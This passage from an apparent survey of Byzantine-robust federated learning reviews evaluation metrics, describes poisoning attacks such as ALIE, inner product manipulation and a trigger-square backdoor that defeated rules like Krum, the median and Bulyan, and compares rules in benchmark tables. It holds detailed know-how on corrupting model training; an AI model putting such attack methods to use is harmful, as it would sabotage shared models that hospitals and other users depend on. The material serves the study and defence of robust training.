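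The share restored does not compare a method with the simplest alternative, which is to discard the damaged model and train a new one with the honest workers. In one test, FedRecover used exact updates in 20% of the rounds and reached about 76%, while ordinary training from scratch for 40 rounds reached about 80% with the same number of exact updates.

### The worst of several attacks

A rule that withstands one attack may fail under another. González and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, preceded by clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing, on fully sorted data from ten honest workers and two Byzantine ones. It performed well under Opt-ALIE and poorly under the two other attacks shown. Their software therefore finds the best accuracy reached during training under each attack and reports the lowest of these values, called the worst-case maximal accuracy.

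The measure can miss the most harmful attack because it uses best accuracy. In the invented runs, the worst case is 67%, under attack B, although attack A leaves the server with a model that has 44% accuracy. *ProDiGy* avoids this by taking the lowest final accuracy, and Sun and colleagues take the lowest mean accuracy over the last ten rounds.

An average over attacks hides even more. In the AGNews tests by Sun and colleagues, the trimmed mean had an accuracy of 75% to 80% under three attacks and 36% to 39% under the other four. The average over all seven is 55%, far from any single result. The worst-case accuracy also depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging the runs for each attack and then taking the lowest average gives 35.9%. Sun and colleagues instead take the lowest accuracy for each random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) and then average over the seeds,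 which gives 30.9%. This assumes an attacker who can choose the most harmful attack for each run. On CIFAR-10, this stricter calculation lowers the worst-case accuracy of their own rule from 77.7% to 73.9%.

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) averages accuracy over all of training, then over four aggregation rules and five attacks. This suits its question of whether changing the workers' loss function helps in general. But averaging over training favors methods that learn quickly at the start, and averaging over rules and attacks can hide a complete failure under a particular rule or attack. The paper adds a separate table for the strongest attack, still averaged over the four rules.

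A method's worst-case accuracy covers only the attacks tested. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, so a paper that tests three weak attacks will tend to report a higher worst-case accuracy than one that tests ten attacks. Methods can be ranked by worst-case accuracy only if they all faced the same attacks.

Researchers can also measure how many Byzantine workers a rule tolerates. González and colleagues plot worst-case maximal accuracy on a grid, with the number of Byzantine workers, f, on one axis and the degree of heterogeneity on the other. The rule tolerates f Byzantine workers if its accuracy stays above a chosen threshold τ for that f and every smaller one. The largest such f depends on how heterogeneous the data is and on τ, which has no natural value. It should be reported with the total number of workers, because four attackers make up 29% of the total when there are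 ten honest workers but less than 4% when there are a hundred.

### Convergence and accuracy

Theorems about robust rules seldom involve accuracy. Accuracy counts correct answers, so a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't affect it, and its slope doesn't show which way to move them. The loss changes smoothly, but no practical method is guaranteed to find a neural network's lowest loss, so the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient of the honest workers' average loss is small. In these papers, "convergence" usually means reaching such a point, and the gradient norm is the length of that gradient.

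Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the remaining error into two parts:

convergence error = Byzantine error + optimisation error.

These correspond to the two terms in the bound of Allouah and colleagues, and only the optimisation error shrinks as training continues. In the worst case, no method can bring the gradient norm below the order of

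√(ρδ) · ζ,

where δ is the share of Byzantine workers the server prepares for, ρ is a coefficient for the quality of the aggregation rule (lower is better), and ζ is the heterogeneity bound that Allouah and colleagues call G. Halving ζ halves this floor, and halving δ lowers it by 29%. Extra rounds don't lower it at all. If an accuracy curve levels off below the clean run, more training may therefore be useless.

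Training can also get stuck in a flat part of the loss where the model is poor, and the gradient norm does not show this. Suppose an attack pushes a network's parameters so far that all its hidden units output zero for every image. The model then gives the same answer to every image, and small changes to the hidden units' weights make no difference. Once the output layer has adjusted, the gradient is zero and training has converged, but accuracy on MNIST is only about 10%.

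The attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues did lasting damage of this kind. On MNIST, 27 of 57 workers attacked for only the first 50 epochs (in this paper, one epoch is one round), but models trained with Krum or the medoid were still useless after 950 more epochs of honest training. In another test, with nine Byzantine workers out of 39, both rules failed at an initial learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, where training was slower.

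In a simulation, the researcher can compute the honest gradient to distinguish two cases of low accuracy. If the gradient is large, the honest workers' updates would still improve the model but the attack is preventing this, so accuracy should rise when the attack stops. If the gradient is close to zero, stopping the attack may not help. Both measurements are needed, because accuracy shows whether the model is useful and the gradient norm helps explain why training stopped improving.

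Training loss on honest data is the loss that the honest workers are trying to lower, averaged over all of them. It can change when accuracy doesn't, because it depends on how confident the model is as well as on whether it is right. In the privacy experiment, the trimmed mean with noise ended with about the same accuracy as plain averaging but a markedly lower loss on test data. This difference matters if a hospital uses the model's scores to decide which patients to examine first. But a few confident mistakes can dominate the loss, so a higher loss doesn't always mean more errors.

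Papers often plot test loss instead of training loss, and neither is necessarily the quantity that their theorems bound. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) plots cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, on test data for twelve methods. It notes that this is neither the training objective of each method nor the gap that its theorem bounds. A falling curve in that plot shows that the model is improving on test data, but it doesn't test the theorem.

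### How fast a method learns

The number of rounds to a target accuracy is undefined if a run never reaches the target, and it doesn't reflect what happens after a run reaches it. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead measured accuracy at a fixed epoch. They compared Bulyan, configured to tolerate nine Byzantine workers, with plain averaging, using 39 honest workers. With batches of 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10, the model learned almost as fast with Bulyan as with averaging. The test had no attacker, so it measured only how much the protection slows learning.

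The ranking of methods can depend on when in training they are compared. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* proposes two algorithms and tests them under the Min-Max attack on two datasets. On both datasets, one algorithm had the lower average loss after 500 steps and the other had the lower average loss after 2,000. The number of steps doesn't measure how much data the workers send, so the paper reports accuracy both after 2,000 steps and after the workers have uploaded 8 mebibytes. Its two algorithms had the highest accuracy under attack by both measures.

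### Counting wrongly expelled workers

Some defences try to identify Byzantine workers and expel them. Two error rates describe how well they do it:

false positive rate (FPR) = honest workers expelled / all honest workers,

false negative rate (FNR) = Byzantine workers kept / all Byzantine workers.

Neither the FPR nor the FNR is enough on its own, because a detector that expels nobody has an FPR of 0 and one that expels everybody has an FNR of 0. The share of correct verdicts can also be high when a detector fails. On FEMNIST, FLDetector flagged none of the Byzantine workers, but 80% of its verdicts were correct because 80% of the workers were honest.

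Expelling workers lowers the Byzantine share of those who remain only if

FPR + FNR < 1.

When Khan and colleagues attacked FLDetector with updates designed to escape it, the sum of the FPR and FNR exceeded 1 in several cases. On MNIST with FedSGD and 20 Byzantine workers out of 100, the FPR was 0.45 and the FNR was 1. The detector expelled 36 of the 80 honest workers and kept all 20 Byzantine ones, whose share rose from 20% to 31%. On Fashion-MNIST, the FPR was 0.62 and the FNR was 0.3. The Byzantine share fell slightly, to about 17%, but only about 36 of the 100 workers remained.

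Khan and colleagues also measured how such errors affect a later repair. On FEMNIST, with both rates at 0.3 and ten opening rounds of exact updates, FedRecover raised accuracy only from 66% to 67%, while clean accuracy was 82%. With twenty opening rounds, it reached 70%. With both rates at 0.5, the expulsions left the Byzantine share unchanged, and every worker's accuracy ended below the attacked global model's.

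*FedGuard* (2025) reports an average error rate, which is the share of a round's Byzantine workers that the server accepts (the false negative rate), averaged over all rounds. This measure suits defences that make a new decision each round, but a server that rejected every update would get a perfect score. The formula is also undefined for rounds in which the server selects no Byzantine workers.

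It can matter more which honest workers a defence expels than how many. A defence could have a low FPR over all workers and still expel the same few unusual ones every time. Sun and colleagues study training that gives extra influence to workers whose data the model fits badly, and these workers send unusually large updates. They therefore measure how often their rule rejects honest updates from this group, and report rates of 0% to 9.7%.

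### What averages hide

Only two of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed report accuracy for individual workers. The rest report one figure for the whole test set, which gives more weight to workers with more examples.

In the FEMNIST runs with the trimmed mean and no attack, individual writers' accuracies varied considerably but clustered around the overall 82%. Under attack, most writers were below the overall 66%, so the published figure was higher than the accuracy a typical writer got.

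Sun and colleagues report the accuracy of the worst-performing 10% of workers alongside overall accuracy. On AGNews, under the worst attack for each seed, the trimmed mean had an overall accuracy of 30.9%, but the worst-performing 10% had 5.7%. Part of such a gap is due to chance, because individual workers often have few test examples. With 20 test images and a true accuracy of 66%, a worker's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 11 points, so the lowest 10% will include some workers whose scores are low by chance. Huang and colleagues instead use the standard deviation across test sets. This measures only inequality, so a model that is equally bad for everyone gets a perfect score.

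Overall accuracy can also hide what happens to individual classes. Khan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, once on the balanced data and once after removing 90% of the images of every class except class 0. They then repeated both runs under the Stat-Opt attack.

| Measurement | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% |
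| Balanced data, class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% |
| Imbalanced data, overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Imbalanced data, class 0 | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Imbalanced data, mean of the ten class accuracies | 52% | 27% |

The model trained on imbalanced data resists the attack better by overall accuracy, losing 20 points while the model trained on balanced data loses 28. But its mean per-class accuracy falls to 27%, well below the balanced model's 42.7%. The results without an attack imply that class 0 made up about half of the imbalanced test set, as it would if the test images had the same ten-to-one ratio as the training images. At that ratio, a model that answered "class 0" for every image would have an overall accuracy of 53%, higher than the 48% that the model trained on imbalanced data reaches under attack.

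## Which attacks overturned earlier claims of robustness?

Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all did well in their first published experiments, in 2017 and 2018. By the spring of 2019, new attacks had broken all four. The theorems behind these rules remained true, because the attacks did harm that the theorems did not rule out and that the first experiments had not tested for.

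### The first tests

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in a preprint that contained only theory. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), added experiments and presented Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent. Its published reviews describe tests on Spambase and on MNIST with a small network. Honest workers computed each gradient from only three examples. With no attacker, Krum did far worse than plain averaging, and one reviewer saw a benefit only once a third of the workers were Byzantine.

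Krum did poorly without an attacker because it uses only one worker's gradient. Each training step therefore used three examples, while averaging used three from every worker. The same reviewer concluded that averaging would remain competitive at realistic failure rates, and voted against the paper. The conclusion about averaging can hold only for mild attacks, since a single worker can control the average completely by sending a long enough vector. Another reviewer asked for a test with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where distributed training would be more useful.

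The attacks of this period were crude. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) describes one that multiplies randomly chosen pieces of the transmitted data by a large negative number. In another, the attackers send a large negative multiple of the sum of all workers' gradients. Both produce vectors so far from the honest ones that a rule based on distances or medians can easily reject them.

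Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean against a less conspicuous attack. They divided MNIST at random among the workers, and the Byzantine workers replaced each label y with 9 − y, then computed gradients as usual. In a third test, each worker trained a complete model, with the Byzantine workers using random labels, and the server combined the models once. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

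| Model | Workers | Byzantine | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, combined once | 10 | 1 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | – |

In the first test, the median recovered 93% of the lost accuracy and the trimmed mean 90%. With the convolutional network, they recovered 59% and 79%. Plain averaging lost 11 points when only 5% of the labels were false. One likely reason is that falsely labelled examples contribute larger gradients than examples the model already classifies correctly, which gave the two attackers more than 5% of the influence.

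These results support robustness only when the honest workers have IID data, at most a tenth of all workers are Byzantine, and the Byzantine workers cannot choose their updates freely. None of the tests used an attack designed to defeat the median or the trimmed mean.

### One poisoned coordinate

El Mhamdi and colleagues were the first to show that an aggregation rule with a convergence proof could still produce a useless model. Their attacker waits for the honest gradients, averages them and adds a number γ to one coordinate of the average. It estimates the largest γ at which the rule would still select the altered vector, and all f Byzantine workers send that vector.

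This is the concentrated shift of order √d that Bulyan was designed to stop. In these tests, √d was about 283 for the MNIST network, which had about 80,000 parameters, and about 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 network, which had about a million.

On MNIST, 50 rounds of attack by 27 of 57 workers were enough to ruin the models that Krum and the medoid produced. On CIFAR-10, 18 of 39 workers attacked throughout. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was down by 33% and the medoid had failed to produce a useful model. Only the exhaustive search for the tightest cluster of n − f updates withstood the attack on both datasets. But it ran with 11 workers, five of them Byzantine, and with larger batches, which make honest updates more alike. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the search is the better rule.

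Bulyan takes a median in each coordinate, so a single extreme value has no effect. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested it with 39 workers, nine of them Byzantine, which is the most Bulyan can tolerate at that size. On both datasets, it matched the accuracy of a plain average over only the honest workers, while Krum and the medoid were less accurate.

This was a fair test of whether Bulyan had fixed the fault in Krum, but it did not cover an attacker that spread the same distance over all the coordinates.

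### Small shifts in every coordinate

ALIE, the attack by Baruch and colleagues, shifts every coordinate by z standard deviations. In a network with a million parameters, shifting each one by one standard deviation gives a total change of length 1,000 standard deviations, the same as the single large change in the earlier attack. Taking the median of each coordinate offers little protection because each Byzantine value looks ordinary on its own.

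The attack does not contradict Bulyan's theorem. El Mhamdi and colleagues had proved that each coordinate of Bulyan's result stays within the order of σ/√d of an honest worker's value, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole update and d is the number of coordinates. Since σ/√d is the typical standard deviation in one coordinate, a shift of that size in every coordinate is within the guarantee.

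Baruch and colleagues used the same two networks as El Mhamdi and colleagues, with 51 workers. In the MNIST test, 12 workers were Byzantine, again the most that Bulyan can tolerate, and z was 1.5. Accuracy without an attack was 96.1%. Every rule lost accuracy under attack. Krum lost the most, followed by Bulyan, the trimmed mean and plain averaging. Krum selected the Byzantine vector outright. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage keeps only 27 of the 51 updates. If all 12 Byzantine updates are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

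On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 59.6%. The first results column of the table shows accuracy when 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Baruch and colleagues report these losses as percentages of the clean accuracy (elsewhere they call a fall from 59.6% to 55.6% a 7% degradation), which the table converts to accuracies. The other two columns come from a backdoor test with z of only 0.2, in which 12 workers trained the model to classify any image with a bright square in its upper left corner as class 0.

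| Rule | Accuracy under ALIE | Ordinary accuracy with backdoor | Images with the square labelled "class 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | about 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | about 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | about 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Krum's accuracy fell to about 40% when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine. Krum uses a single update, so even a few attackers gain full control whenever it picks one of theirs.

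Plain averaging did best in every column because the honest workers dilute the shift. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, a shift of one standard deviation moves the average by 0.2 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend averaging, since older attacks defeat it easily. The result also depends on the settings. When they raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in the attackers' training in another backdoor test on MNIST, plain averaging kept an ordinary accuracy of 95.6% but learned the backdoor perfectly.

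### Updates that point backwards

A month after the ALIE preprint, *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploited a different weakness to attack the median and Krum. Earlier theorems limited the distance between the server's result and the true gradient. Near the end of training, the gradient is small, so the result can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

In the example for the median, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction, even though that value came from an honest worker.

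The same thing happens with more workers. If 12 of 25 workers send values below every honest one, the median is the smallest of the 13 honest values. For normally distributed values, that minimum averages 1.67 standard deviations below their mean. The attack therefore reverses the direction in any coordinate where the true gradient is smaller than 1.67 standard deviations. Xie and colleagues prove a weaker limit of 0.29 standard deviations that does not require a normal distribution.

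Krum would reject extreme values, so against Krum the attackers send the gradient multiplied by −ε, where ε is small. The proof that Krum selects this vector requires many honest workers, for example more than 52 when ε = 0.5.

Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and began the attack at epoch 100. They used the largest number of Byzantine workers that each rule can tolerate, which is 12 for the median and 11 for Krum. Large reversed gradients broke the median, and small ones broke Krum. The late start helped the attackers because the gradient had had time to shrink, but a real attacker could also wait. The Krum test had only 14 honest workers, so its results at small values of ε are for cases that the proof does not cover.

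Xie and colleagues propose a new definition of robustness, under which the expected result must never have a negative inner product with the true gradient. This fixes the fault they found, but it is not sufficient, because a server that always returned zero would satisfy it and learn nothing. Yin and colleagues had already pointed out this problem for robustness in general.

### Why small shifts add up

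In 2019, Baruch and colleagues remarked in passing that all existing defences treated each round separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi built their argument on this point in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. A rule may limit the harm in each round and still fail, because the attackers can repeat the same push every time.

In the earlier idealised example with 50 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, ALIE shifts the trimmed mean by 0.16 standard deviations per round. The average of the 38 honest values varies by about the same amount by chance, so nobody could detect the shift in one round. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 16 standard deviations because they all have the same sign, while the chance variations partly cancel and add up to about 1.6.

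As the model drifts away from its best setting, the honest gradient grows until it cancels out the shift, and the drift stops. A smaller learning rate reduces the effect of the noise, but it scales the gradient and the shift equally, so the model ends up in the same wrong place.

According to the theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues, no rule can avoid this without a memory of earlier rounds. A simplified version of the argument compares two situations, each with 25 workers and a model with one parameter, w.

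In the first, five workers are Byzantine. The honest workers all send the gradient μw, so the best value of w is 0. The Byzantine workers send μw − s in every round.

In the second, every worker is honest but the data is noisy. Each worker sends μw − s with probability 1/5, and μw otherwise. The average gradient is μw − s/5, so the best value of w is s/(5μ).

In a typical round, the server receives five low values and 20 high ones in both situations. (This ignores the chance variation in the number of low values in the second.) A rule that looks only at the values must therefore return the same model in both, and that model is at least s/(10μ) away from the best one in at least one of them. If δ is the share of Byzantine workers and σ² the variance of an honest gradient, the unavoidable excess loss is of the order

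δσ²/μ.

More rounds don't reduce it, since each new round looks the same in both situations.

A server that records which worker sent each value can distinguish the two situations. After 100 rounds of the first, the same five workers have each sent the low value 100 times and the others have never sent it. After 100 rounds of the second, every worker has sent it about 20 times.

Worker momentum puts this memory into the updates themselves. With β = 0.9, the running average that an honest worker sends has 23% of the standard deviation of a single gradient, and with β = 0.99 it has 7%. To stay within the honest range, an attacker has to shrink its shift in the same proportion. For IID data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error caused by the attackers then falls towards zero as training gets longer, provided that β moves closer to 1 and the aggregation rule meets their conditions.

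However, a running average includes gradients from older models. At β = 0.9, gradients from ten or more rounds ago still have 35% of the weight, so the model must change slowly for them to remain useful. Who applies the momentum also matters, because if the server does so after aggregation, the shift is already in the result. ALIE's own tests used a momentum of 0.9, but Baruch and colleagues do not state whether the workers or the server applied it.

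Karimireddy and colleagues tested worker momentum on CIFAR-10 under several attacks, including ALIE and inner product manipulation. Momentum generally made the aggregation rules, including older ones such as Krum and the median, more accurate under attack. This suggests that the rules had been weak partly because the updates they received were noisy.

### When plain averaging wins

Peng, Li and Ling (2024), in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found that plain averaging has a smaller error than the robust rules, both in theory and in their experiments, if the attackers can only change labels and the honest workers' data differ enough. So a rule that does better against attackers who can send any vector, the hardest case, does not always do better against weaker ones.

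This is partly because false labels limit what an attacker can send. In logistic regression, the predicted probability of an answer and the probability given by the label differ by at most 1, so the gradient has a maximum length whatever the label. Each update has weight 1/n in the average, so with f attackers the error of the average is f/n times the distance between the false updates and the honest ones.

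The other part is the effect of robust rules on unusual honest workers. In the earlier example, ten honest workers together train a linear classifier, each on a single digit. If every digit has a characteristic pixel like the one for sevens, the model has 100 weights, connecting ten pixels to ten answers. An eleventh worker is Byzantine and holds sevens labelled as twos.

The median returns 0.02 for each of the 100 weights, so the model learns nothing about any digit. The average draws on every worker, including the false one. Its squared distance from the honest average, summed over the weights, is 0.011, compared with 0.098 for the median. With averaging, the model still begins to confuse sevens with twos, but the damage is mostly limited to those digits.

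The false update in this example is only slightly farther from the honest average than a typical honest update. The median protects the model against this mild outlier by discarding information from the honest workers' updates.

The order reverses with IID data, as in the MNIST tests by Yin and colleagues, where the average did worst under false labels. Honest updates were alike in those tests, so the median lost little by ignoring extreme values. A ranking of rules therefore depends on what the attacker can do and how the data is divided. A group of hospitals that fears labelling errors more than sabotage could choose the wrong rule if it relied on a ranking obtained under ALIE. But averaging offers no protection if one of the hospitals' computers might send arbitrary vectors.

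### Passing a list of attacks

Every defence in this history withstood the attacks it was originally tested against. Those results still stand, but they put no limit on the harm other attacks could do. A general claim of robustness remains unproven however many attacks fail, and one successful attack refutes it. With 11 Byzantine workers and a million parameters, the attackers choose 11 million numbers in every round. ALIE and inner product manipulation each test only a tiny part of that space, defined by a formula with a single adjustable number (z and ε respectively).

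A robustness theorem can cover every vector a Byzantine worker might send, but only when its conditions hold, and in these experiments they often didn't. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires the true gradient to be at least about 59 times as long as the standard deviation of a worker's estimate. Xie and colleagues attacked late in training, when the gradient is short and this condition is harder to meet.

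The condition in the theorem for the median is even harder to meet. Yin and colleagues require more than four times as many honest workers as the model has parameters, and a logarithmic factor raises the number further. Their logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so the theorem would need more than 31,000 honest workers, but the experiment had 38. Their theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

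The median's good result on MNIST was therefore evidence about one attack on one dataset, and no theorem extended it to other attacks or datasets. Worker momentum has a stronger theoretical basis, but its proof assumes IID data. When data differs across workers, their honest updates differ too, and an attacker can still hide malicious updates among them.

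## Which aggregation rules do best when tested side by side?

No aggregation rule has come first in every comparison, and the best rule usually changes with the attack, even within a single study. The most useful comparisons run many rules in one code base, so that only the rule changes and the network, data and attacks stay the same. The table gives the set-ups of three such comparisons.

| Study | Datasets | Workers | Byzantine workers | Division of data | Attacks | Seeds |
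|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 17 | 4, 6 or 8 (CIFAR-10: 2, 3 or 4) | Dirichlet, α = 0.1, 1 or 10 (CIFAR-10: 1 or 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 60 | 6, 9 or 12 in the test of momentum | IID and Dirichlet | 6 | 5 |
| Shi and colleagues | MNIST | 10 or 30 | 2 of 10, 5 of 30 | sorted by label | 9 | not reported |

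### Five attacks, four winners

Allouah and colleagues tested Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. They ran each rule alone, after bucketing, and after their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing. All honest workers used momentum with β = 0.9. In the ALIE and inner product manipulation (IPM) attacks, the malicious workers searched at every step for the scale that moved the server's result farthest from the honest average.

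The table gives the best test accuracy (%) on MNIST within 800 steps, with four of the 17 workers Byzantine and very uneven data (α = 0.1). Plain averaging with no attackers reached 98%.

| Rule | ALIE | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 10 | 13 | 51 | 87 | 10 |
| Krum, bucketing | 45 | 36 | 56 | 48 | 95 | 36 |
| Krum, mixing | 78 | 70 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 70 |
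| Geometric median | 92 | 66 | 94 | 58 | 97 | 58 |
| Geometric median, bucketing | 40 | 45 | 96 | 91 | 98 | 40 |
| Geometric median, mixing | 81 | 75 | 94 | 86 | 97 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 69 | 19 | 33 | 28 | 64 | 19 |
| Coordinate-wise median, bucketing | 56 | 43 | 70 | 51 | 94 | 43 |
| Coordinate-wise median, mixing | 81 | 75 | 93 | 85 | 97 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 76 | 70 | 37 | 27 | 90 | 27 |
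| Trimmed mean, bucketing | 56 | 43 | 70 | 51 | 94 | 43 |
| Trimmed mean, mixing | 79 | 80 | 95 | 85 | 96 | 79 |

The rule a researcher would recommend depends on which attacks they test. The geometric median on its own does best under ALIE. The geometric median after bucketing does best under label flipping and sign flipping, but its accuracy under ALIE is only 40%. The trimmed mean after mixing has the best worst-case accuracy, though it comes first only under IPM. Krum with mixing leads under the mimic attack by a hundredth of a point.

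Mixing raised each of the four rules' lowest accuracy, by 17 points for the geometric median and by more than 50 for the others. Five runs are enough to establish those gains but too few to rank the four rules when combined with mixing. The trimmed mean's 79% has a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, so its 4-point lead over the geometric median could easily be chance.

### How mixing and bucketing change the updates

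With four Byzantine workers among 17, mixing replaces every update with the average of the 13 updates nearest to it. At least nine of those 13 are honest, even when the update being replaced is Byzantine. Krum still returns only one vector, but that vector is now an average that includes at least nine honest updates, which probably explains most of Krum's rise from 10% to 70%.

The gain for the trimmed mean is harder to explain. Its robustness coefficient κ is already within a constant factor of the best possible when n is well above 2f, so mixing should not improve the order of its worst-case error. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain the improvement. Mixing also adds computation, since the server has to compare every pair of updates. Krum already makes these comparisons, but the trimmed mean alone does not require them.

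Bucketing did worse because it raised the Byzantine share. Pairing 17 updates gives nine groups (one of them a single update), and four attackers can corrupt four of the nine, so their share rises from 24% to as much as 44%. The trimmed mean then drops the four highest and four lowest values and keeps only the middle one, which is the median, so the two rules have identical rows in the table.

Bucketing helped all four rules against the mimic attack, which bucketing's designers had also introduced. Under ALIE, however, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 40%. Whether bucketing appears to help or harm therefore depends on which of these attacks a study uses.

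The size of the groups also matters. Allouah and colleagues set it with a formula from the bucketing paper, n/(2f) rounded down. On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers among 17, this gives groups of four. Two of the resulting five groups can be corrupted, which raises the Byzantine share from 12% to as much as 40%. Under ALIE, the coordinate-wise median after bucketing stayed at about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, even when the data were spread fairly evenly across workers (α = 10), and the geometric median barely reached 30%. Groups of two would have left at most two of nine groups corrupted, and might have done better. With six or eight Byzantine workers, the formula gives groups of one, which means no bucketing.

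### From a configuration file to a heat map

The twelve rows above cover one number of attackers and one degree of heterogeneity. ByzFL, a library by González and colleagues, automates the same kind of test for many combinations of settings. The researcher lists the values to try for each setting in a single file, and the program trains a model for every combination.

Their sample file trains a small convolutional network on MNIST for 800 steps with ten honest workers. It lists:

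- one, two, three or four Byzantine workers;
- three γ-similarity divisions, with γ = 1, 0.66 and 0.33;
- the median and the trimmed mean, both after clipping;
- sign flipping and ALIE;
- three random seeds.

Multiplying these gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 training runs. The program measures test accuracy every 50 steps. It then draws a heat map for each rule, with one cell for each pair of f and γ. The colour of a cell shows worst-case maximal accuracy, which is found by taking the best accuracy reached under each attack and choosing the lowest. Each map has 12 cells, and each cell summarises six runs.

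The library adds attackers to a fixed number of honest workers, so going from one attacker to four raises the Byzantine share from 9% to 29%. Each extra attack in the file would require 72 more runs, which helps explain why attack lists stay short. A heat map based on two attacks can look much better than one based on six.

In the library's published example, the trimmed mean after clipping and mixing withstood Opt-ALIE but not two other attacks. Nearly the same combination had the best worst-case result in the tests by Allouah and colleagues. The example had a smaller share of attackers (two of 12, or 17%, compared with 24%), but its data was fully sorted and so more uneven. Mixing averages ten of the 12 updates. If both Byzantine updates are among the ten, the average leaves out two honest workers, and under full sorting these may be the only ones with images of a particular class. That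 would explain the failure, although the example includes no test of this.

Blades is an earlier library of the same kind as ByzFL. González and colleagues describe it as code for reproducing one paper's experiments, not designed for others to build on. This seems to contradict the Blades paper, which lists extensibility as a design goal and includes code for adding new attacks. Both libraries let a researcher run a full grid of experiments from one file. ByzFL's practical advantage is that its rules and attacks also work outside the training program, on any set of vectors.

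### When plain averaging comes first

Li and colleagues used Blades to compare the older rules with three newer ones. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie farthest out along it. ClippedClustering shortens long updates, groups the updates by direction and keeps the larger group. SignGuard filters updates by their length and by how many of their entries are positive or negative. Blades credits ClippedClustering to *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Shenghui Li, Edith Ngai and Thiemo Voigt.

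In the main comparison, when workers took one local step per round, label flipping and sign flipping did little harm to most rules, but ALIE and Min-Max did a lot. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median each failed under several attacks, while the three newer rules withstood most of them. Min-Max usually changes the update more than ALIE does. The larger change does more damage if the rule accepts it, but it is also easier for a rule such as DnC to detect.

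The ranking changed when workers took 20 local steps. On Fashion-MNIST, sign flipping greatly reduced accuracy for most rules even when only 15% of the workers were Byzantine. ClippedClustering was the only rule that lost little accuracy under every attack in this test. It came closest to being the best rule overall in the study, but its designers chose the six attacks used.

A separate test in the same paper had different results. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 under the ALIE attack and varied the use of momentum. The table shows some of their test accuracies, in percent.

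| Rule | 10% Byzantine, no momentum | 20%, no momentum | 20%, server momentum | 20%, worker momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.1 | 73.5 | 59.9 | 85.9 |
| ClippedClustering | 85.8 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 83.1 |
| DnC | 85.8 | 68.6 | 50.0 | 83.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.0 | 66.7 | 41.3 | 81.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 69.4 | 27.9 | 14.3 | 52.2 |

The full results cover nine cases, combining three shares of Byzantine workers with three uses of momentum. Plain averaging had the highest accuracy in eight of them and was 0.06 points behind the trimmed mean in the ninth. Some of its leads are too small to matter, such as the 0.3 points over ClippedClustering with 20% Byzantine workers and no momentum, but none of the four robust rules gave a clear benefit in any case. The paper does not discuss this, and its advice to prefer rules that combine several techniques is based on its results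 for the other attacks.

The reason is the dilution that Baruch and colleagues observed in 2019. In the Blades sample code, ALIE shifts every coordinate by one standard deviation. If 12 of 60 workers are attackers and the honest values are normally distributed, this moves the plain average by 0.2 standard deviations, and the trimmed mean and the median by about 0.3.

This calculation explains why averaging does best, but not why the median does so much worse than the trimmed mean, since the attack shifts both by about the same amount. The median also did poorly with 10% Byzantine workers. One possible cause is that real gradients are often skewed. A few examples pull strongly in one direction while the rest pull weakly in the other, so the median differs from the mean even without an attack.

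Averaging still has no defence against a single worker that sends a vector with a large enough norm. Its results here are useful as a control because they show when a robust rule does worse than averaging under an attack, and so adds to the attack's harm.

### Changes to training can matter more than the rule

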